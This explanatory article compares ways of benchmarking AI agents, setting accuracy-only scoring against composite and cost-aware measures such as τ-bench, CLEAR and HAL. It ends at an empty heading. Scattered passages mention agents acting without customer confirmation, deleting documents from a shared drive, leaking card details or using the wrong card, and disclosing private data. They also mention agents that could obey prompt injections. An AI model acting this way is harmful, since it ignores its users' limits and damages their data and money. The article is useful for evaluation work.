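# How to benchmark AI agents: accuracy, cost, speed, reliability, security and privacy

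## How an AI agent gets its score

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. This software, called the scaffold, includes the prompts, tools, memory and control loop. It gives the model a task and a list of tools it can call, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's booking system. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so the scaffold carries out the calls the model writes, feeds the results back to it, and repeats this until the model stops or reaches a limit. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers, and anyone choosing between two agents will usually start by comparing their benchmark results.

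A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading each one. A task sets a starting situation and a goal. A grader, which may be a short program, another language model or a person, then decides whether the agent reached the goal. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, and its trajectory is the record of everything the agent did. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, that message is part of the trajectory, and the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

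Writers use the word "harness" for two different pieces of software. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it means the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), it means the software that runs agents on benchmark tasks, records them and grades them, which is better called the evaluation harness. Anthropic uses the word for both, with an adjective to tell them apart. The difference matters because changing the scaffold changes the agent being tested, while changing the evaluation harness should not.

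### One task from start to finish

τ-bench (the Greek letter is tau) tests agents on customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, invented a shop and an airline for it. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a written policy, and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer. It works from an instruction that the agent never sees. For one airline task the paper prints the whole trajectory of an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which passed.

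The customer, Mia Li, is instructed to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and if there are several options she wants the cheapest. She has three bags, wants no insurance, and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on the card ending in 7447. She is also instructed to volunteer only information the agent asks for.

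Several of the airline's rules apply to this request. A reservation can use at most one certificate. A gold member in economy can check three bags free, and each further bag costs $50. The agent must list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes before making it. The tools enforce some rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the others itself, for example by working out how many bags the customer should pay for.

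The agent first asked the customer for her user ID, then about the type of trip, date, cabin, passengers and insurance. It looked up her profile and found a gold membership, two credit cards and two certificates, worth $100 and $250. It searched for direct flights and found two, leaving at 1 and 6 in the morning. The customer mentioned that she would not leave before 11 only when the agent offered her these flights. The agent searched again and found four connections through Atlanta, two at 7 in the morning and two in the evening. It offered the evening ones, at $255 and $261, and she took the cheaper. When she asked to use both certificates, the agent replied that only one was allowed, proposed putting $250 on the certificate and $5 on the card, got her agreement and called the booking tool. The agent used 11 of the 30 actions that the benchmark permits: seven messages and four tool calls.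 Only the last tool call changed the database.

The grader ignores nearly all of that. Yao and colleagues had written down in advance the one change to the database that a correct run should make. For this task it is a one-way economy booking on those two flights, with three bags, no bag fees, no insurance, and the payment split as above. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one that this change would produce. In some tasks it also checks whether the agent's messages contain certain pieces of text, such as a price that the customer asked for. The score of a run, r, is the product of the two checks:

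r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a run that fails either check scores 0. Mia Li's booking matched, and the run scored 1. It would have scored 0 if the agent had put her on the cheaper 7 a.m. connection, charged the $5 to her other card, or never answered her.

An agent's accuracy is the average of these scores. Yao and colleagues ran each task at least three times and found that the GPT-4o agent solved 35.2% of the airline tasks and 61.2% of the retail ones. Their combined figure of 48.2% gives the two domains equal weight. Giving every task equal weight would produce about 53%, since there are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The models are long out of date, and 24 of the airline tasks have known faults, according to the benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, but the procedure is still the usual one. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds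 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also call tools. Leaderboards tend to print the score beside the model's name. Zhang and colleagues object to this because the scaffold also helped to produce the score.

### What the average leaves out

The score leaves out cost, so an agent with the same accuracy at ten times the price would hold the same rank. Each run of the GPT-4o agent on a retail task cost about $0.38, plus $0.23 for the simulated customer. Almost 96% of the agent's share paid for text that the model read, mainly the policy and the tool descriptions. Cost may also be hard to predict. Providers charge for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request.

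The score also leaves out time. Yao and colleagues say that some planning methods might be too slow to help a customer who is waiting for a reply, but their scoring would not penalize an agent for using one.

Accuracy doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have an accuracy of 60%. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the steady one will solve 60% of the tasks on all eight attempts, and the erratic one will solve fewer than 2%. Real agents lie between the two. The GPT-4o agent solved over 60% of retail tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was under 25%. A business can find the steady agent's failures and route those tasks to a person, which it can't do with the erratic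 agent.

A score based on an agent's final result can miss what the agent did to get there. The τ-bench grader checks the final database, so it can pass a run that broke the rules, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent might return a customer's order without first asking for confirmation. Mia Li's agent did ask, but it would have scored the same if it had not. Failed runs can also cause damage. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy, one of which sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

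In the airline task, the simulated customer is who she claims to be, and the flight records contain only flight data. In real use, a caller may be an impostor, and a web page or database entry may contain hidden instructions meant to make the agent act against its user, an attack called prompt injection. If no task in a benchmark includes prompt injection, an agent that would obey every hidden instruction can get the same accuracy score as one that would ignore them all.

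The score also doesn't measure how the agent handles private data. In the Mia Li run, which passed, the caller gave a user ID, the only identification the airline's policy requires. The agent then told her the date of birth on file, the last four digits of two credit cards and the value of two certificates. That may be acceptable service, but the check on the agent's messages only looks for required text and doesn't penalize disclosures, so the agent could also have read out her home address and email without lowering its score.

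Pass-or-fail grading loses the most information about failures, because it gives them all the same score. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical agents on a web benchmark. One abstains from answering, and the other leaks the user's credit card details online while trying to solve the task. Both score zero. In the logs of the runs behind their leaderboard, which reports cost alongside accuracy, they also found real agents that had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. The grading also creates a bad incentive, because abstaining on a solvable task always scores zero, while a reckless attempt might score one. A developer who tunes an agent for accuracy alone will therefore favour the reckless attempt, however much it might harm the user.

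### How the single number became usual

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a broader test for language models, called HELM. It covered 30 models and 16 core scenarios, including question answering and summarization. The metrics were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, and the test covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Earlier benchmarks had often used a separate test set for a quality such as toxicity, but Liang and colleagues wanted to measure every quality in the same scenarios to reveal trade-offs. Accuracy and robustness mostly rose together across the models, with some sharp exceptions. One model's score on a reading test fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when small changes, such as typos, were made to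 the text.

Early agent benchmarks mostly returned to reporting one success rate. Rabanser and colleagues call this the "dominant paradigm" and cite WebArena, which sets tasks on websites, SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, and AgentBench, which covers a range of interactive environments. Even τ-bench, which introduced the measure of repeated success, uses the plain average as its main metric. The reasons were practical. Researchers can score a language model's text answer in several ways after the fact, whereas each agent run needs a working environment, and checking the final state of that environment is quick and leaves little room for dispute. The practice has been slow to change. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) cites a review of 84 papers from 2023 to 2025 that found capability metrics in 83% of them and human-centred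 or economic metrics in only 30%.

Researchers disagree about whether to change how agents are scored, and how. Defenders of the single success rate hold that it makes agents easy to compare, because everybody computes it in the same way, and gives developers a clear target. Kapoor and colleagues want cost reported next to accuracy, and ideally time as well, so that a buyer can see what each extra point of accuracy costs. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a separate quality, which has to be measured with repeated runs and under altered conditions. Another argument, from security, is that evaluators should attack an agent while it does useful work, since an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless. The most sceptical view is that if tasks contain errors or agents can pass them by shortcuts, the accuracy score may misstate how well an agent would do the real job, and reporting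 other measures beside it will not correct the error.

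## The case for a single headline score

People rank agents by accuracy alone more out of habit than on principle. The best case for doing so comes from the work of people who build benchmarks and capability indices, although few of them set out to defend the practice.

A single score gives developers a clear target. A developer who tracks only accuracy will keep a scaffold change that raises it from 40% to 45%. If the developer tracks five measures and the change improves three but worsens two, they have to decide how much each one matters before they can tell whether the agent got better. A single score also lets outsiders follow progress without knowing how any particular agent works.

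### Replacing a benchmark when it wears out

A benchmark stops being a useful target once it is saturated, meaning the best agents all score so high that nobody can tell their accuracies apart. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI recommends building one by dropping at least one restriction of older reasoning tests, which used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could finish in several hours. Models have saturated many of these older tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

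A new test can include images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. In May 2026, the best models scored around 40%. A test can also include longer tasks, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones in common use, or tasks that only people can grade. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. A test can even include problems that no human has solved, as long as a program can check the answers.

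Harder tests take more time and money to build, and they may not stay hard for long. No model had reached 40% on GraphWalks, a test of handling very long inputs, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%. Epoch AI also concedes that unsolved problems may not suit a simple accuracy score. That is a problem if harder tests are meant to keep such a score useful.

A headline score can stay in use while the tests behind it change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages several benchmarks. In June it removed one of them and upgraded three, replacing a telecom test descended from τ-bench with a harder banking one. The company regularly makes such updates to keep the index, in its words from August, "the most useful synthesis metric for developers". Scores from different versions of the index come from different tests, though, so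 readers can't compare them directly.

Defenders of accuracy can also argue that cost figures go out of date too quickly to belong in a ranking. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that eight days of launches had changed which models offered the most intelligence for their cost. Three of the new models cost between $0.21 and $0.31 per task, compared with the $0.32 recorded for GLM-5.2 a week earlier. Two others scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 at roughly a third of its $2.75 per task. New models change accuracy rankings too, but a provider can also change the price of an existing model, which leaves its accuracy the same. If evaluators record how many tokens each run used, readers can apply the current price, which removes much of the problem.

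### Benchmark scores tend to rise together

If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others, then a single number loses little information. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far one number can go. They assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then:

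score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise from there. The formula also shows how benchmarks saturate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 4 (an invented figure), gains at that rate would raise the best score from 50% to 90% in one year and to almost 99% in two. After that the score can barely rise, even if capability keeps growing at the same rate.

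They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so the fit relied on models tested on several benchmarks to link them together. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. The capability number also accounted for 85% of the variation in how long a task each model could handle, measured by the time people need for it. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

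Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between the index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks. Developers use such indices too. Anthropic has an internal version that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

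This is good evidence that accuracy on one test predicts accuracy on another, but it has two limits. First, Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so data that span a long period produce high correlations. The correlations may be weaker among the current models a buyer is choosing between. Second, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a statistical analysis to find one large component in the scores and a smaller one of borderline significance. The smaller one, named after Anthropic's Claude models, marks models that are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. An index that averages over this pattern could therefore understate how well such a model works as an agent. Researchers also disagree about the number of components. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three and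 another that found only one.

Distances on such a scale also depend on the assumptions behind it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase as from 115 to 130. The index is safer for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are.

Training experiments offer a different kind of evidence. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long office-type tasks and tested it on five outside benchmarks. Its accuracy rose on all five, by 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points. The training included no software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The team carried out only one full training run, so the size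 of the gains is uncertain. An earlier paper with the same two lead authors, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), reports similar gains after training on a simulated computer-parts shop. Both teams work at Surge AI, which builds training environments for agents and so has an interest in showing that such training carries over.

Mehta and colleagues criticize the success rate because an agent may learn the quirks of its training environment instead of a general skill. They propose testing the agent on outside benchmarks, which they also score by success rate. Someone who defends accuracy as the headline score could fully accept that proposal.

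The same experiment gives some reason to hope that a capable enough agent will also become reliable. Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work on 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before and after training. The share of runs in which it ran a formal test of its own code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the training had not explicitly rewarded testing. Epoch AI likewise suspects that models will get better at catching the careless errors they make during larger tasks.

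Simple arithmetic also supports this hope. If attempts are independent, an agent with 60% accuracy whose failures are spread evenly across tasks will rarely solve the same task eight times in a row, but an agent with 99% accuracy will do so on at least 92% of tasks, however its failures are spread. This arithmetic only covers repeated attempts under unchanged conditions, not reworded requests, broken tools or prompt injection. Researchers would have to measure many agents to learn whether failures from those causes also become rarer as accuracy rises.

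A reader can't answer that question from capability indices, because they are built from benchmark scores alone. Ho and colleagues note that their model omits speed and price.

### Weighting several measures into one score

In a second form of the view, cost, security and other qualities also matter, and the headline number includes them. The evaluator puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1.

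The table compares two invented agents. Agent A is accurate and secure but expensive, while agent B is cheaper and somewhat less accurate and secure. The last two columns show each agent's total under two sets of weights, listed in the order accuracy, cheapness, security.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cheapness | Security | Weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
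| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.78, which is higher than B's. With the second set, B's total is higher, although neither agent has changed. A bank might reasonably choose the first set, and a shop that wants an agent to answer questions about opening hours might choose the second. If accuracy has twice the weight of security, A has the higher total until the weight of cheapness reaches about 0.21.

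### CLASSic

The best-known lists of what to measure come from work on business agents. One of them, CLASSic, stands for cost, latency (how long the agent takes to respond), accuracy, stability and security. In *Top of the CLASS*, Wornow, Garodia and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark on 2,133 real conversations between users and chatbots, from seven fields including banking and healthcare. The model only has to read a user's message and pick which of 423 workflows to trigger, so the benchmark measures classification and doesn't cover carrying out a long task.

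The best language model reached 76.1% accuracy, and the models compared differently on the other measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 99.8% of the jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 78.5%. GPT-4o cost 5.4 times as much as the cheapest model.

Two of the four authors were executives at Aisera, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the other two were Stanford students, according to Aisera (2025). The company's own account, *AI agent Benchmarking Framework*, adds its product to the comparison. On IT requests, Aisera's agent picked the right workflow 82.7% of the time, compared with 59.4% to 62.9% for agents built on three general models. Aisera measured stability by how often an agent was right on both of two attempts. Its own agent scored 72.0%, and the others scored 52.7% to 57.1% and cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much.

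These results are weak evidence that specialized agents are better in general. Aisera tuned its agent for this kind of work and ran the general models in ReAct, a common general-purpose scaffold. Aisera also left security scores out of its table, although it describes its agent in the text as less vulnerable to manipulation than agents built on Gemini and GPT-4o.

CLASSic presents its five measures side by side, so readers can weigh them as they like. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adopts the same five headings to assess the field.

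### CLEAR

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, went a step further and gave a formula for combining the measures. CLEAR stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Efficacy is mainly accuracy, and assurance covers security and keeping to company policy. Several of the measures have formulas of their own:

- cost-normalized accuracy = accuracy ÷ cost per task in dollars × 100
- cost per success = total cost ÷ number of successful tasks
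- policy adherence = 1 − (policy violations ÷ policy-critical actions)

For latency, Mehta measures the share of tasks that an agent finishes within a time limit, such as 3 seconds for customer support. For reliability, Mehta uses the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. Mehta calls this pass@k, but researchers usually call it pass^k, and most use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

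The composite score is:

CLEAR = w_C × C + w_L × L + w_E × E + w_A × A + w_R × R

Each weight is 0.2 by default, and users can change them. Mehta suggests 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance in financial services. Cost and latency first need rescaling so that the cheapest agent in the test gets 1, the most expensive gets 0, and the rest fall in between.

Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks and repeated 60 of them ten times to measure reliability. The paper contains no composite scores, so those in the last column below are calculated from its published figures, using the formula with equal weights, policy adherence as A, and the eight-attempt success rate as R.

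| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per task | Latency | Policy adherence | Success on all 8 attempts | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 s | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 s | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 s | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 s | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 s | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 |
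| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 s | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 |

The most accurate agent comes last. One reason is that the measures have unequal influence despite their equal weights. Rescaling stretches cost and latency over the full range from 0 to 1, so each can move the composite by 0.2. The agents' accuracies are within 5.4 percentage points of each other, so accuracy can move it by only about 0.01. An agent's score also depends on which other agents are in the test. If Reflexion were removed, ReAct-GPT4 would become the slowest and most expensive agent, and its composite would fall from 0.63 to 0.44.

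Several figures in the paper's abstract come from other people's work. Mehta presents 50-fold differences in cost at similar accuracy as a finding, but credits them in the body of the paper to *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Mehta's measured costs differ by a factor of 19. The fall from 60% success on one attempt to 25% on eight comes from τ-bench. Mehta's own agents had success rates of 68% to 74% on one attempt and 52% to 73% on eight, a much smaller drop.

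The abstract also reports that optimizing for accuracy alone makes agents 4.4 to 10.8 times more expensive, which is the range in Aisera's table. In Mehta's table, the most accurate agent costs 4.1, 16.5 and 19 times as much as the three agents the paper recommends as efficient. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of Generative and Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) nevertheless repeats both the 50-fold and 4.4-to-10.8-fold figures as CLEAR's results.

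The measured figures have problems too. Domain-Tuned's reported rate of succeeding on all eight attempts is higher than its rate of succeeding on one, which is impossible on the same tasks. The 60 repeated tasks may have been easier for it than the full 300, but Mehta doesn't say so. Weighting the paper's results for each type of task by the number of tasks gives Domain-Tuned an accuracy of 73.4% and ReAct-GPT4 70.5%, which reverses their order in the main table. Mehta also places ReAct-GPT-o3 on the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on another, although Domain-Tuned beats it on every measure in the table.

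Mehta's main argument for the composite is that it predicts success in production. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments rated how ready the agents' results were for use. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 with CLEAR and 0.41 with accuracy alone. This suggests that experienced buyers care about more than accuracy. But nobody checked how the agents performed after deployment, and Mehta doesn't give the weights used to calculate the CLEAR scores for the 0.83 correlation.

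The paper lists no employer for Mehta, whose name also appears on the two Surge AI papers. CLEAR doesn't test a Surge AI product, so any conflict of interest is less direct than Aisera's. Given the errors, CLEAR is more useful as a list of things to measure than as evidence about which agents are best.

### What an average hides

The main objection to a composite score is that it hides trade-offs. A reader who sees only that agent A scored 0.78 and agent B 0.71 can't tell that A cost far more to run. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of 852 tasks drawn from one company's work sessions, concluded that explaining how systems behaved required cost, running time and several measures of quality as well as final scores.

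The problem is worse for rare disasters. Mehta writes that a single unauthorized disclosure of data can invalidate an otherwise perfect performance, but the CLEAR formula treats it as a small deduction. With equal weights, one extra policy violation in every hundred policy-critical actions lowers an agent's score by 0.002. Among the six agents Mehta tested, saving about five cents per task would offset that, even if the violation exposed a customer's medical records. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average.

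Defenders of composites can reply that evaluators should publish the weights and components along with the total, as Artificial Analysis does. Version 5.0.1 of its index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Category scores can differ widely from the total. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. The total would mislead a company that wants an agent for office work, which would do better to use the category scores.

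Evaluators can also set a minimum score that an agent must meet regardless of its other strengths. Mehta proposes that an agent for critical work should succeed on all eight attempts at least 80% of the time, and none of the six agents in the CLEAR test reaches that level. A minimum handles rare disasters better than a weight does, although evaluators still have to choose the minimum.

Publishing the components lets the bank and the shop each rank A and B by their own weights, which neither could do from the totals alone. It doesn't show which weights are right, though, and whoever picks the default weights still decides which agent tops the leaderboard.

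## The case for reporting cost and time with accuracy

A developer can often raise an agent's accuracy just by spending more on each task, most simply by letting it retry after a failure. AlphaCode, a system for coding contests, solved almost no problems with one attempt at each, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Agents That Matter* to argue that evaluations must control for cost. Otherwise, they say, developers will build extremely expensive agents just to top a leaderboard.

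They compared three published agents with three much simpler ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The published agents run the code that a model writes and respond when it fails the example tests supplied with the problem. LDB debugs the code, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model reflect on its mistake before trying again. The simple agents only call a model again:

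- Retry calls the same model up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same, but raises the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, on later attempts.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table gives averages over five passes through the benchmark, from the journal version of the paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025).

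| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| LDB (GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as debugger) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| GPT-4 without a scaffold | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. It also solved slightly fewer than GPT-4 did without a scaffold. The cost of both LATS and warming comes from calls to GPT-4, so a change in GPT-4's price would barely affect the ratio. LDB matched warming's accuracy at 2.6 times the cost.

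This matters even to researchers who don't care about cost. The papers behind these agents had not compared them with plain retrying, so nobody could tell whether the gains in accuracy came from debugging and reflection or from the extra attempts. But the evidence is narrow, because HumanEval problems are short and come with tests the agent can use to decide when to try again. An airline agent has no such test, and a second attempt could leave the customer with two bookings. The journal version also includes a counterexample in which OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat retrying with GPT-4o even when both used the same amount of computing.

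Developers who record cost can also tune an agent to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They started from DSPy, a framework that can improve an agent by putting up to eight worked examples in its prompt. The user pays for the model to read those examples on every call, so the researchers searched for prompts that combined high accuracy with few example tokens. With GPT-3.5, the running cost fell by 53%, to about $0.17 per 100 questions, and accuracy stayed at around 50%. With Llama-3-70B, the cost fell by 41%, and accuracy was 60.1%, compared with about 62% for DSPy's own methods. The search cost $3 to $4 and, compared with DSPy's cheapest method, paid for itself after about 1,300 questions.

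### HAL and the Pareto frontier

Many of the same researchers then built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, to measure cost on a larger scale. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, testing 9 models on 9 benchmarks that cover web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service. HAL records the dollars and tokens that each agent uses, and plots accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if every agent that beats it on accuracy or cost does worse on the other.

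Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard lists these three agents for USACO, a set of programming contest problems. All three use the same scaffold. The words after the model names are the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | 53.1% | $24.60 |
| o4-mini, high | 64.8% | $77.28 |
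| GPT-5, medium | 69.1% | $116.63 |

Each agent solves more and costs more than the one above it, so all three are on the frontier when compared only with each other. Each extra percentage point of accuracy costs about $4.50 when moving from the first agent to the second, and about $9.15 when moving from the second to the third.

A buyer with many tasks can also mix two agents, by sending each task to the first with probability p and to the second otherwise. The expected results lie on a straight line between the two:

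accuracy = p × A₁ + (1 − p) × A₂

cost = p × C₁ + (1 − p) × C₂

Splitting the USACO tasks evenly between the two o4-mini agents gives an accuracy of about 59% for $51. The upper edge of a plot of all such mixtures is called the convex hull. HAL uses this edge as its frontier, and includes the point at zero cost and zero accuracy because a buyer can always choose not to use an agent.

The hull can rule out an agent even when no single competitor is both cheaper and more accurate. In the HumanEval table, this happens to GPT-4 without a scaffold, which solves 89.6% of the problems for $1.93. Sending 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same and solve about 91%.

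Cost can also distinguish between equally accurate agents. On SciCode, which tests whether agents can implement scientific algorithms, o4-mini without tools and o3 with tools tie for first place at 9.2%. The o4-mini agent cost $1.74, while the o3 agent cost $111.11.

### Expensive models and longer reasoning

In the HAL study, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier, on average. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had by far the lowest token prices the paper quotes, was on it for seven. A very cheap agent gets onto the frontier easily because few others cost less, so being on it doesn't mean the agent is accurate enough for a given job.

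Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found that the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most cases, but the 21 include ties, where accuracy was the same at both settings. The higher setting for Anthropic's models was also modest, at 4,096 tokens.

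HAL's models all date from 2025, and Princeton University has stopped adding new ones while the team works on reliability. For newer models, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured score, time and cost together, using agents that operate a desktop computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The scores give partial credit, so they aren't strictly accuracies.

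Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 91.6%, on OSWorld, an established set of desktop tasks. They took about the same time, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.11 per task and Astra cost $0.71. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 75.0% at $7.39 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.9% at $2.91. A buyer would therefore waste money using Astra for simple tasks but might need it for hard ones. No model with downloadable weights was on the frontier for cost or time on either benchmark.

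The new results also help to explain when extra reasoning is worth paying for. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium left its OSWorld score unchanged and roughly doubled time and cost. On OSWorld 2.0, the same change raised the score from 35.3% to 59.9%. Going from medium to high then added 0.2 points and increased the cost by 72%. Testing a model at only one setting can therefore make it look wasteful or weak, depending on how hard the tasks are.

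### Cost per solved task

A low cost per task can mean that an agent works efficiently or that it gives up early. *EarlyEval* (2026) lists the cost of running three models in the same coding agent, OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive on SWE-bench Verified, at $935 for 500 tasks, compared with $760 for GPT-5.5. On another coding benchmark, Commit0, it was the cheapest, at $64 for 54 tasks, compared with $300 for GPT-5.5. A reader needs the accuracies as well to tell whether Gemini solved the Commit0 tasks efficiently or gave up on them early.

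Cost per solved task, which CLEAR includes as cost per success, counts the money spent on failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposed the measure for language models, and *Efficient Agents* (2025) calculates it for agents by dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, a user needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success. Suppose one agent stops early, costs $0.20 per attempt and solves 10% of tasks, while another costs $1.00 per attempt and solves 60%. The first costs $2.00 per solved task and the second costs $1.67, even though each attempt with the second costs five times as much.

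This calculation assumes that the user can recognize a success and that retrying eventually produces one. If an agent can never solve a task, its cost per success on that task is infinite, but an average over the whole benchmark doesn't show this.

Cost per solved task can also favour a cheap agent too strongly, because it leaves out the consequences of failures. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks. The most accurate solved 76.7% at $0.52 per task, or $0.68 per solved task. The cheapest solved 65.7% at $0.10 per task, or $0.16 per solved task. Over 100 tasks, the most accurate agent solves 11 more than the cheapest and costs about $42 more, so each additional solved task costs about $3.80. If a person has to finish every task that the agent fails, and that work costs more than $3.80 per task, the most accurate agent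 is cheaper overall.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends publishing the cost per solved task together with the success rate, the cost of failure, the token budget, the model size and the rule for handling invalid runs. The paper also gives a reason to keep measuring cost after accuracy saturates. One model passed every task in two of its test sets at the lowest reasoning setting. At a higher setting, the model passed them all again but used twice as many tokens.

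### When prices change

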